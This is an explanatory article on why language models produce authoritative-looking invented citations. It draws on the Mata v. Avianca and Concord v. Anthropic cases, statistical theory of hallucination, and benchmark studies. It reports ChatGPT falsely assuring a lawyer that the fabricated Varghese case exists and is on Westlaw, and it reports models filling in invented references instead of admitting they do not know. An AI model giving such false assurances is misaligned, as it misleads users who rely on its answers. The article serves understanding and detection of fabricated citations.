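# Why citations invented by language models look authoritative

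## What an invented citation looks like, and how a model writes one

Large language models, which power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, sometimes cite court cases, journal articles, docket numbers and identifiers that do not exist. Researchers and judges usually call this error a hallucination. The invented citations typically have the parts of a real citation in the right order, with a plausible name or number in each, and even lawyers, who read citations as part of their job, have filed them in court. How models learn and produce text explains why they can get the format right while inventing the facts. Understanding this matters for training models to be honest and for spotting invented citations.

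The first such case to draw wide attention in the US federal courts was *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on claims against airlines. In a brief of March 2023, Mata's lawyers argued that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and they cited *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). That case does not exist, and one of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got it from ChatGPT. In June, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and set out what actually appears at the locations given in the invented citations.

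### The parts of a legal citation

A case citation gives the case's name, location (volume, publication and page) and date in a fixed format, so that anyone in a law library can find the decision, according to Boston College's law library guide. For courts below the Supreme Court, writers also add the name of the court, according to a University of Houston-Downtown guide. In the *Varghese* citation, "F.3d" means the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints decisions of the federal courts of appeals, and "11th Cir." means the appeals court that covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. ChatGPT also produced excerpts of the supposed opinion, which included a docket number, the number a court gives a case when someone files it.

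Page 1339 of volume 925 falls within *J.D. v. Azar* (2019), a D.C. Circuit decision on whether the government may deny abortions to unaccompanied minors in immigration custody. It has nothing to do with airlines. Each field, or part, of the invented citation compares with reality as follows.

| Field | What ChatGPT wrote | What is really there |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd. | No party named Varghese in the Eleventh Circuit since its electronic filing began in 2010 |
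| Volume and reporter | 925 F.3d | A real volume |
| First page | 1339 | A real page, 48 pages into *J.D. v. Azar*, which starts at 1291 |
| Court | 11th Cir. | A real court, but the decision on that page comes from the D.C. Circuit |
| Year | 2019 | The right year for the volume |
| Docket number | 18-13694 | The number of *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |

Almost every field in *Varghese* is plausible on its own. The docket number is from the right period, since a real Eleventh Circuit decision of February 2019, *Jeudy v. U.S. Attorney General* (2019), has the number 18-12000. The invented panel of three judges is plausible too. Castel noted that one of them, Patrick Higginbotham, belongs to the Fifth Circuit, but he sometimes sits on the Eleventh Circuit as a visitor, according to the Fifth Circuit's chief judge, Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. The fields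 fail in combination, because no single case has all of them.

Castel's findings allow a rough count of which connections survived. He looked up nine citations, six of them inside the *Varghese* opinion itself, whose volume and page belong to some other federal case. In five of the nine, the court named is the court whose ruling really appears there. The year does better. Castel gives the true year for eight of the nine places, and the invented year matches every time. Reporter volumes come out in order, so a volume number all but fixes a year, and ChatGPT had evidently absorbed that regularity without having a case to attach to it. (Nine citations from one lawsuit, which a judge picked as examples, are no basis for an error rate.)

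Two of the nine give real cases the wrong citations. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a 1996 Supreme Court decision, at 516 U.S. 217, but the *Varghese* opinion cites it as 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008). The volume number is the same, but the reporter is wrong, and the year has been changed to match volume 516 of F.3d. Similarly, *In re BDC 56 LLC*, at 330 F.3d 111 (2d Cir. 2003), is cited to volume 330 of the Bankruptcy Reporter, with the year changed to 2005 to match that volume. The model may have kept a fragment of each real citation and filled in the rest by pattern.

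The opinion is well written over short stretches. Willison's *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* reproduces the passage the lawyers quoted, which opens with "Appellants argue that the district court erred in dismissing their claims as untimely" and soon arrives at "We agree." Appeals judges do write like that. Over a page or two, though, the opinion contradicts itself. The suit starts as Susan Varghese's wrongful-death claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese, who was denied boarding on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. His bankruptcy is under Chapter 7 and later, without explanation, under Chapter 13. The text stops without a conclusion. Castel granted that the invented decisions had traits "superficially consistent with actual judicial decisions" but called the legal analysis in this one "gibberish". Another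 invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, confuses the District of Columbia with Washington state and cites itself as a precedent.

Schwartz's first prompt asked ChatGPT to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and it answered in general terms without citing any case law. It produced these cases only after he typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases". He later said that he had trusted them because of their "indicia of reliability", such as the case captions and judges from the correct locations. Castel found Schwartz's explanations shifting and contradictory, so that account deserves some caution, but the cases did have the features he listed.

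### A real article under the wrong name

A different kind of error appeared in May 2025, in music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at the company, had filed a statement about sampling, with a footnote citing "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" by Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel, in volume 78 of *The American Statistician*. No article with that title exists. The link in the footnote leads to "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events", by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke. *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, printed the two citations for comparison.

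Anthropic's lawyer Ivana Dukanovic (2025), in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, told the court that a colleague had found the real article with a Google search. Dukanovic then gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. Her team missed these errors when it checked the citation, though it corrected the volume and page numbers and confirmed that the article supported Chen's point. Claude had also introduced smaller errors in nearby citations: it changed "Computing Necessary Sample Size" to "Sample Size Estimation" and added the word "Lower" to the name of a firm, Windward Environmental.

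A scholarly citation gives authors, title, journal, volume, pages and year, and often a DOI, a permanent identifier for the article. The link that Claude received ends in the article's DOI, which consists of a prefix for the publisher, the journal's serial number, the year 2024 and an article number. A model can therefore get the journal and year from the link, but to get the title and authors right it has to open the page or remember the article. Dukanovic does not say whether Claude opened the page, but the pattern of right and wrong fields is what one would expect if it had worked from the link alone and made up the rest.

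Dukanovic called this "an honest citation mistake and not a fabrication of authority". The publishers replied in Concord Music's *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) that Chen's statement "contained hallucinations generated by Claude". In the Northern District of California's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination", but found the matter less serious than it had first appeared, because the article exists and a person had found it. She struck the paragraph that relied on it.

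### Fabricated, misdescribed, or beside the point

The two lawsuits illustrate a distinction that any count of errors depends on. A *fabricated reference* cites a work, case or record that does not exist, such as *Varghese*. A *misdescribed reference* cites a real work but gets some details wrong, as Chen's footnote does. The distinction is not always clear. Without the link in Chen's footnote, a reader who searched for its title and authors would find nothing. The *Zicherman* citation combines the name of a real case with the address of a different one. A workable test is whether the correct fields are enough to find one real work. Researchers who draw the line elsewhere will report different rates of fabrication from the same output.

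A citation can also be accurate in every field but point to a source that does not support the claim. The *Varghese* opinion has several of these. In a discussion of bankruptcy stays, it cites *In re Rimstat* by its correct name and location, but the real decision is about sanctions for a lawyer's misconduct. Elrod wrote in February 2026 that the problem now often takes this form. By then, a public database listed 239 US cases of lawyers filing hallucinated material. The brief before her court had 16 fabricated quotations, most of them attributed to real cases, and it said one decision had reversed a sanctions award that the decision had in fact affirmed. Someone has to read the cases to find these errors, because looking them up only confirms that they exist.

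### How a model writes a citation

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words; a long number usually takes more than one. At each step the model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A procedure called *decoding* picks one token, adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole citation is therefore a product of the probabilities at each step:

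P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens, and the bar means "given the text before it". (The user's request is part of that text at every step.)

Some of these steps are much harder than others. Only a few continuations make sense after "925 F.", including "3d". A page number has to follow "925 F.3d", and hundreds would look right. If training has tied the case name to one page, that page gets most of the probability. Otherwise the probability is spread thinly over many candidates, and decoding still has to pick one. The model could in principle stop and write that the page is unknown, but legal writing contains few examples of citations that stop there.

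A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly decoding favours the most likely tokens. At temperature T, decoding raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. If three candidates have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, decoding takes the top candidate every time, which makes the output more repeatable but no more accurate. If the most likely page number has a probability of only 3 per cent, a model at temperature zero will still print it every time, and readers can't tell from the printed number how low its probability was.

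The probabilities come from training, which has two main phases. Developers first train a *base model* on an enormous collection of text, adjusting its weights (internal numbers) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. A base model continues documents, so if it is given the opening of a legal brief, it writes more of the brief, including citations. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers. In *preference optimisation*, developers shift it towards answers that human raters prefer, or that score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts those preferences. Many developers also reward correct solutions to problems that a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding.

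A model can draw the facts in an answer from memory or from documents. *Recall from memory* means that the model answers using only what training left in its weights. *Retrieval* means that a search tool or the user puts documents into the text the model reads, so it can copy a title instead of remembering one. Schwartz told the court that he had taken ChatGPT for something "like a super search engine", but the version available to him in early 2023 worked from memory. Today's assistants can often search, but a model can still skip the search or fail to open a page, and then write the citation from memory.

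### What "confidence" can mean

People say that a model cites non-existent cases "with confidence", and the word covers at least three things that can come apart.

Anyone with access to a model's output probabilities can read the probability of each token, but this measures how likely the text is, not how likely a claim is to be true. A model that can express one fact in several ways divides its probability among them, so each wording may score low even when the model gives the same fact every time. A citation's high average probability may also come largely from its easily predicted parts, such as "F.3d" and the brackets.

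Researchers can also study a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output. They can train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers whether, say, a reference is real. If the probe succeeds, the activity carries information about reliability, whether or not any of that information appears in the text.

The last kind of confidence is in the wording. When Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big legal databases. Most users see only this kind of confidence, because a chat transcript doesn't show whether the page number 1339 had a probability of 2 per cent or 90 per cent. A model's *calibration*, the agreement between how confident it is and how often it is right, can be good for one kind of confidence and poor for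 another.

### Three claims about the authoritative look

The weakest claim among the usual explanations is that models reproduce the conventions of authoritative writing more reliably than its particulars. *Varghese* fits this well, though the conventions have to include regularities such as which year belongs to which volume. Testing the explanation properly requires scoring many references field by field.

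A stronger claim is that models use the form because it looks authoritative. To show this, we would need evidence beyond correct formatting that the impression made on readers shapes the output, for instance because raters in post-training rewarded answers that looked well sourced. Schwartz's transcript provides little evidence for this. ChatGPT's first answer had no citations, and they appeared when he asked for case law, as they also would if the model simply filled in whatever format the request called for.

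The remaining claim, that the polish hides low confidence, holds only if the model's confidence is in fact low. The tokens of an invented page number would have to be less probable than those of a real one, or the model's internal activity would have to differ, while the wording stayed equally assured. If the model is as confident in a false page number as in a true one by every available measure, the polish hides nothing and the model is just wrong.

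## Statistical theory: why the form is learned and the details are not

Models reproduce the form of a citation more reliably than its details, which is to be expected from how they learn. Every citation to the third series of the Federal Reporter puts a volume number before "F.3d" and a page number after it, so a model can learn the format from any of them. But it can learn that *J.D. v. Azar* is at page 1291 of volume 925 only from text that mentions that case, because nobody could work out the page from the case's name or subject.

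In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) call facts of this sort *arbitrary* and contrast them with *systematic* facts, which follow from a rule. A model can get a systematic fact right, such as 572 being less than 120,523, without having seen it. A citation contains both kinds. The first page and the docket number are arbitrary, but the year is nearly systematic once the volume is given, which explains why ChatGPT's invented years fitted its invented volumes so well.

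Titles have a recognisable style, but no rule gives their exact words. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", while DeepSeek and Llama gave titles about algebraic methods and algorithms for playing games. All three are plausible titles for a computer science dissertation, but none is Kalai's. The chatbots also gave the wrong years, 2002, 2005 and 2007, instead of 2001.

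### Facts that occur only once

Kalai and Vempala proved a lower limit on how often a base model must generate false statements when it produces text freely, even if its training text contains no errors. They assume a large set of plausible statements, for example about who ate what for lunch, where and when, in which false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The training text consists of n documents drawn at random, each containing at most one of these statements, and only true ones. They also assume that, given the training text, all statements absent from it are equally likely to be true, which they call regularity.

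They also define calibration for a model that writes. Such a model is calibrated if all the statements it produces with a probability of about z have an average probability of z in real text. The definition concerns statements because token-level calibration guarantees very little. Old models that predicted each word from the previous two had well-calibrated token probabilities but mostly produced gibberish.

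The proof relies on the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method from the 1950s for judging how much a sample has missed. It takes the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. If a fifth of the statements in the training text are one-offs, roughly a fifth of the next batch of real statements will be new. A calibrated model has to give new statements about that much probability too. But it has no means of telling the true ones from the false, and the false ones are far more numerous, so they receive almost all of it. The result is

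H ≥ M − C − 3e^(−s)/r − √(6 ln(6/r)/n)

H is the share of the model's statements that are false, and M is the share of training statements that occur exactly once. C is the model's miscalibration, from 0 to 1. Falsehoods outnumber facts by at least e^s to one, and r is the accepted risk that the bound fails. With a million documents and a risk of 1 per cent, the last term is only about 0.006. So if half of all posts about lunches occur exactly once, a calibrated model will make up roughly half of what it writes about lunches.

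Regularity is the most debatable assumption. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that it leaves a model practically no chance of producing a new truth. They think this is wrong for science, where known patterns make some conjectures more likely than others, but the assumption seems fair for page numbers.

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experimental test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 facts about films, and varied the share of facts that occurred only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100 per cent, false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent of the output. The gap between the two percentages is consistent with the bound, because the models also became less calibrated as the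 share of one-off facts grew.

They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. In the smallest model, repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times near the end of training, which deliberately worsens calibration, cut false statements by about 40 per cent. In two versions of GPT-2, repetition helped only at the start of training, where it cut false statements by 8 to 10 per cent. The direction of the effect supports the theorem, but the models were small and the facts were highly structured.

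### Judging a statement and writing one

Kalai and colleagues reached a more general result by asking how well a model could classify statements as valid or invalid. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The training distribution, p, contains only valid text. The base model's error rate, err, is the total probability that its own distribution, p̂, assigns to E.

The same model can serve as a judge. Give it a mixture of texts, half from the training distribution and half picked evenly from the errors, and count a text as accepted if its probability under p̂ is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The share of texts that this judge gets wrong is err_iiv, for "Is-It-Valid". Then

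err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration: the difference between the probability that p̂ gives to all the accepted texts together and the probability that p gives to them.

The bound follows from the judge's two kinds of mistake. Suppose it accepts a tenth of the errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a tenth of what the model writes. Now suppose it rejects valid texts that make up a tenth of real writing. If δ is small, about a tenth of the model's output must also lie below the threshold. Valid texts can account for only a little of that output, because they are few and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so most of it consists of errors. The bound has a factor of 2 because valid texts and errors each make up half of the mixture.

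This explains why models learn the form of a citation but not its details. A model trained on millions of examples can easily tell "F.3d" from "F.d3", so the bound does not imply errors in the format. But a model that can't tell the real first page of a case from a false one will also write false page numbers.

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues give a version that includes prompts and the answer "I don't know". Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random. The training text contains N examples, and a *singleton* is a question whose answer appears in exactly one of them. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

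err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, m is 364. Take 100 million training examples, of which 20 million concern people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is 0.20, the next two terms come to about 0.005 and 0.015, and a base model with perfect calibration must give a wrong date at least 18 per cent of the time. The limit is nearly exact, since a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the singleton rate.

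The singleton rate is the share of mentions, not of people, that belong to people mentioned only once. Suppose a small collection has 1,000 mentions of birthdays: 200 people appear once each, and 40 celebrities appear 20 times each. The singleton rate is 20 per cent, although 83 per cent of the people are singletons. The theorem assumes that users ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. A lawyer looking for an unusual precedent asks about rare cases far more often than the training text mentions them, so the error rate in such use could be much higher.

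All this applies to base models. Their training objective pushes δ towards zero, because if it were large, simply scaling the probabilities of the accepted texts up or down would improve the model's predictions. OpenAI's own plots for GPT-4 show good calibration on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. A model can also escape the bound by abstaining. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. (Why post-training often fails to teach abstention is a separate argument, about how tests score it.)

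### The exception for published works

Kalai and Vempala exempt citations from these theorems in their abstract, although the theorems seem to fit invented citations. They mention article citations as an example of arbitrary statements, but see "no statistical reason" for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once, "like references to publications such as articles and books". Authors want readers, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on CVs, on university web pages and in several indexes, and only very recent publications should appear just once.

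That is a guess about training text, which they introduce with "one could imagine". Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, tested a similar idea by searching two open collections of training text, with 6.1 and 1.4 trillion tokens, for the titles and first authors of 6,048 papers. For papers with four citations or fewer, the average number of matches was close to zero. Such papers make up 44 per cent of the 1.9 million in their full dataset. The search will have missed some mentions that differed slightly in capitals or punctuation, and outsiders can't search the training text of commercial models at all, but the exemption looks doubtful for a large part of the literature. It may be even more doubtful for docket numbers, because the standard citation of a published case leaves them out.

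Rarity can't be the whole explanation. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the title and year of a paper and asked them to list its authors. For papers with at most two citations, more than 98 per cent of the names in the real and generated lists, taken together, did not match. For the most-cited papers, which have thousands of citations each, the figure was still 36 per cent for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and 17 per cent for Claude. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 reproduced computer science references almost word for word only when the paper had more than about 1,000 citations. The theorem does not explain why a model would fail on a reference that it has seen fifty times.

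### Limited memory

Kalai and Vempala themselves suggest limited capacity: a model may have many more parameters than there are articles, but those parameters have to store much else besides titles. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, separate the two causes in a single formula. There are N possible questions, each with one of K answers at random. A learner sees M of the answers and has B bits in which to store them. Its error rate is at least

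(M/N) × D(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The second half is the error from guessing about facts the learner never saw. In the first half, D(B/M) is the lowest possible error rate on facts it did see, given B/M bits for each. With ten possible answers, storing a fact perfectly takes about 3.3 bits, so 160 bits hold 48 facts. If the same 160 bits must store 100 facts, even the best storage method gets about 28 per cent of them wrong, although all 100 were in the training data.

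When a model's memory is limited, citation format has an advantage over citation details. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, proved for an idealised learner that memory used for reusable rules leaves less for arbitrary facts, and that learning the rules well doesn't guarantee learning the facts. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that training prioritises structured knowledge because it improves prediction more. For example, the order of fields helps a model predict every citation in the training text, whereas a particular page number helps with only a handful.

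Guo and Li explain why a model with limited memory can end up asserting falsehoods confidently instead of forgetting facts and leaving fields blank. Their model has seen every true statement in training and must score each plausible statement for truth, with a penalty like the one used in training. The best strategy gives all true statements the same high score, and gives that score to a fraction q of the false ones as well. The fraction depends only on the available memory, because the strategy needs log₂(1/q) bits per fact. At ten bits per fact, about one false statement in a thousand passes as true. If there are a million plausible false references for each real one, about a thousand of them pass as true.

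To test this, Guo and Li fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, to recognise either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs. The false ISBNs had realistic publisher prefixes. In both cases the results came within 14 to 22 per cent of the theoretical limit. The model's earlier training made fine-tuning faster, but it didn't measurably improve the trade-off between memory and error, even for ISBNs, so familiarity with a format is little help in telling which well-formed identifiers are real.

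If the same holds when models write citations, their internal confidence will be as high for some invented references as for real ones, and the idea that polish hides low confidence will be wrong in those cases. This is far from certain, because the experiment trained a model to judge whole identifiers, not to write them token by token.

Some failures may also have less to do with what the model has stored than with whether it can retrieve it. When Zhong and colleagues let GPT-4o choose among four complete author lists, it did far better than when it had to produce one. Even for papers with at most two citations, it scored 79 per cent after a correction for lucky guesses. The researchers conclude that the model often has the information but fails to retrieve it. It may instead have recognised who works on what, without remembering the paper. Its score did fall when the false lists included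 a real collaborator of the first author, but it stayed far above chance.

### What the probability of a citation measures

An invented example shows how form can mask uncertainty in the numbers as well as on the page. Suppose a citation has 40 tokens. The model gives 32 of them, which belong to the form, a probability of 0.98 each, and the other 8, which carry details, a probability of 0.2 each. The usual average for probabilities that multiply is the geometric mean:

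(0.98³² × 0.2⁸)^(1/40) ≈ 0.71

Suppose a model gives each of a citation's 32 formatting tokens a probability of 0.98 and each of its 8 detail tokens a probability of 0.2. The probability of the exact citation is then 0.98³² × 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 750,000, even though the geometric mean per token is 0.71. If all 40 tokens had a probability of 0.98, the chance of the exact citation would be about 45 per cent. Longer formatting makes the mean even less informative. With 72 formatting tokens around the same 8 details, it rises to 0.84, though the details are no more certain.

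A model can give a whole citation a very low probability even when it has memorised the reference. If someone asks for "a paper on sampling error", thousands of real papers would do. A model that had memorised 100,000 suitable references perfectly, and chose evenly among them, would give each one a probability of 1 in 100,000 without ever inventing anything. It is more informative to look at where in the citation the uncertainty falls. A low probability at the first author's name may only reflect a free choice among real works. Once the author, title and journal are there, usually only one first page is correct, so a probability of 0.2 for the page number given is a much better sign that the model hasn't memorised the right one.

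### What decoding adds

The theories so far concern the probabilities that a model learns. Other explanations blame decoding.

Some errors come from random sampling. If the model gives the correct page number a probability of 60 per cent, ordinary sampling will produce a different one 40 per cent of the time. A lower temperature will prevent many of those errors, and there is some evidence for this. In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), descriptions of molecules by the model Llama-3.1-8B became less factually consistent as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) also treats it as typical for models to hallucinate more at higher temperatures.

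But fabrication persists at temperature zero, where decoding always picks the most likely token. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open models at four temperatures with questions about people, things and details that the supplied documents did not contain. At temperature zero, GLM 4.5 invented answers to about 1.6 per cent of these questions and Qwen3 235B to more than 20 per cent. For most models, higher temperatures reduced fabrication. Answering from documents is a different task from recalling references from memory. Randomness can corrupt a reference that the model has only partly learned, but it can't explain fabrication at temperature zero.

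Decoding also never revises earlier text, so once a model has named a case that doesn't exist, no page number it adds can be correct. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with false claims. When asked separately, ChatGPT could identify 67 per cent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87 per cent, so at least some of the later falsehoods did not come from missing knowledge. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) notes that always choosing the most likely token doesn't prevent this, since a model that wrongly calls someone a doctor may go on to write a doctor's biography.

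Later experiments support the general effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models made more mistakes when their context contained more of their own earlier mistakes, and larger models were no less prone to this. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that models often repeated wrong answers from earlier in a conversation and became more confident after seeing them. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), some models did much worse on number puzzles after reading a faulty draft, even when they had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, though others partly recovered.

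None of these experiments involved citations, and they show more about how an error grows than about how it starts. Kalai and colleagues point out that writing one word at a time is not a statistical handicap, since any distribution over whole documents can be written as next-word probabilities. A model that matched real legal writing perfectly would never begin the name of a non-existent case. Kalai and Vempala accept that real models, because of their computational limits, may still begin text they can't complete truthfully. The *Varghese* opinion only partly fits the idea that a model stays consistent with its earlier text, since the plaintiff changes halfway through.

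The remaining explanation is that models complete a pattern once they have begun it, since training text rarely breaks off to admit ignorance, as Kalai and Vempala observe. The author lists that Zhong and colleagues collected provide more direct evidence. For papers with a single author, the models named 2.5 people on average, of whom 2.3 were invented. Rarity can't explain the extra names, because those papers had no other authors to recall. The models were producing a list of more typical length.

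Among GPT-4o's author lists that had at least one name right, the error rate rose from 34 per cent for the first name to 76 per cent for the tenth. This also fits pattern completion, but later authors may appear less often in the training text, since many citations shorten the list to the first name and "et al." The prompt required a list of names and offered no way to decline, so the model's tendency to fill the list came partly from the request.

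## Tests of recall: which references and which details models get right

Researchers test a model's recall by asking it for references without giving it a search tool, then looking up each one in bibliographic databases. In studies from 2026, the share of invented references ranges from about a tenth to nearly all, depending on the model, the subject and the rule for counting a reference as real. The studies largely agree on which papers models remember but seem to contradict each other on which details models remember.

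### Famous papers and invented ones

Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and told it to leave a field blank if it was unsure. Niimi then checked all 100 references by hand on Google Scholar. Fifteen were correct in every detail, 68 described a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper.

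Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model gave a fabricated reference, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by P. Chitturi, B. Raghunathan, R. Sciandra and J. Sikora. It listed the paper in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* for 2010, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1–10.

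No such paper exists, but Niimi found likely sources for several parts of the citation. Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan are real marketing researchers who published together on emotions and product preferences in 2007, though the model got both their initials wrong. "RFM and CLV" opens the title of a 2005 paper by Peter Fader, Bruce Hardie and Ka Lok Lee. The journal is real too. One of its 2013 articles starts on page 291 of volume 14, issue 4, which suggests that the journal numbers its pages continuously through each volume. If it publishes one volume a year, volume 12 belongs to about 2010, and the first issue would indeed start at page 1. The numbers fit each other, as the years and volumes did in *Varghese*.

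Niimi identified these sources by resemblance, and nobody outside OpenAI can trace what the model drew on. But the pattern is common, and *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) also found author lists that recombine plausible surnames from the right field.

For the papers that did exist, Niimi measured how closely GPT-4.1's version resembled the true record, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. The score rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count:

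similarity ≈ 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

By this formula, a paper with 100 citations scores about 0.53 and one with 10,000 about 0.94. The line explains 56 per cent of the variation in the scores. A reference can score fairly high and still contain serious errors. One scored 0.80 even though its co-authors, journal, volume and pages were invented.

Niimi also reports two thresholds, neither of which is a sharp boundary. The first, about 90 citations, is the midpoint of a fitted S-shaped curve, and Niimi interprets it as the point where the model begins to shift from composing references to recalling them. The second is about 1,200 citations, above which GPT-4.1 often reproduced the record almost word for word. That figure is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the group of near-perfect copies, and GPT-4.1 misdescribed several papers far above it, including one with more than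 19,000 citations. For that paper, it gave the right authors, led by Ian Goodfellow, but added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title. Goodfellow has two famous papers with almost the same title, and Niimi suggests that the model merged similar records.

A hundred references from one model aren't enough to show where such thresholds lie. Niimi notes that another study, *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026), also found invented references in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

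### How often newer models invent references

Of these tests of scholarly references, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers the most models. The researchers took 69 passages from published papers and removed one reference from each. They asked 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply the missing reference in full, with a DOI or an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research. Any real paper counted, even if it didn't support the passage.

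Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4 per cent had a title that matched no indexed paper. Another 30.9 per cent named a real paper with an identifier that led to it, and 12.0 per cent named a real paper but gave a wrong identifier or none. One model, for example, gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. Only 14.9 per cent of responses were correct in every field the researchers checked.

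The five models released in 2026 did better, fabricating 35.3 per cent of their references and getting 31.8 per cent fully correct. The fabrication rates may still be higher than in ordinary use, because 50 of the 69 passages came from papers in which the researchers had already found a fabricated reference at that spot. Such passages may concern topics on which it is hard for models to recall a real paper. The identifiers the models gave matched those in the published fabrications only 0.1 per cent of the time, so the models weren't repeating them.

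Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer in 52.1 per cent of its responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 14.9 per cent, both explaining that they could not supply reliable bibliographic information. The other 24 models each declined in fewer than 3 per cent of responses, and most never did.

Abstention complicates any ranking of the models. Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2 per cent of all responses, but 21.3 per cent of the references it did give were fabricated, so it declined in only some of the cases where it would have invented one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, fabricated 13.0 per cent. At the other extreme, the small model Ministral 3B fabricated 98.4 per cent and never produced a real paper with a working identifier.

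Models do better when they can choose which papers to cite. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave GPT-5.5 the title, authors and abstract of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, in any format. The researchers could verify 78.3 per cent of the references at low reasoning effort and 84.8 per cent at high effort, where the model works through more intermediate text before answering. Only 6.8 per cent of the high-effort references had not even a possible match in the databases, and some of those may be real works that the databases lack.

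More reasoning may help the model recall papers or lead it to choose better-known ones, and the experiment can't separate the two. The test also required only that a reference have the right first author and a rough match for the rest of the author list.

### Cases and statutes

The available test for court cases, *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026), turned 1,000 US court opinions into research questions and asked 21 models for the authorities each court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. The score combines the share of the court's authorities that the model named with the share of the model's citations that the court had also cited. It doesn't measure whether the cited cases exist. A real and relevant case that the court didn't cite counts as an error, so a score of 7 doesn't mean that the other citations were invented. The results do show that models can rarely reproduce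 the volume and page of particular precedents, even when the question comes from the opinion that cites them.

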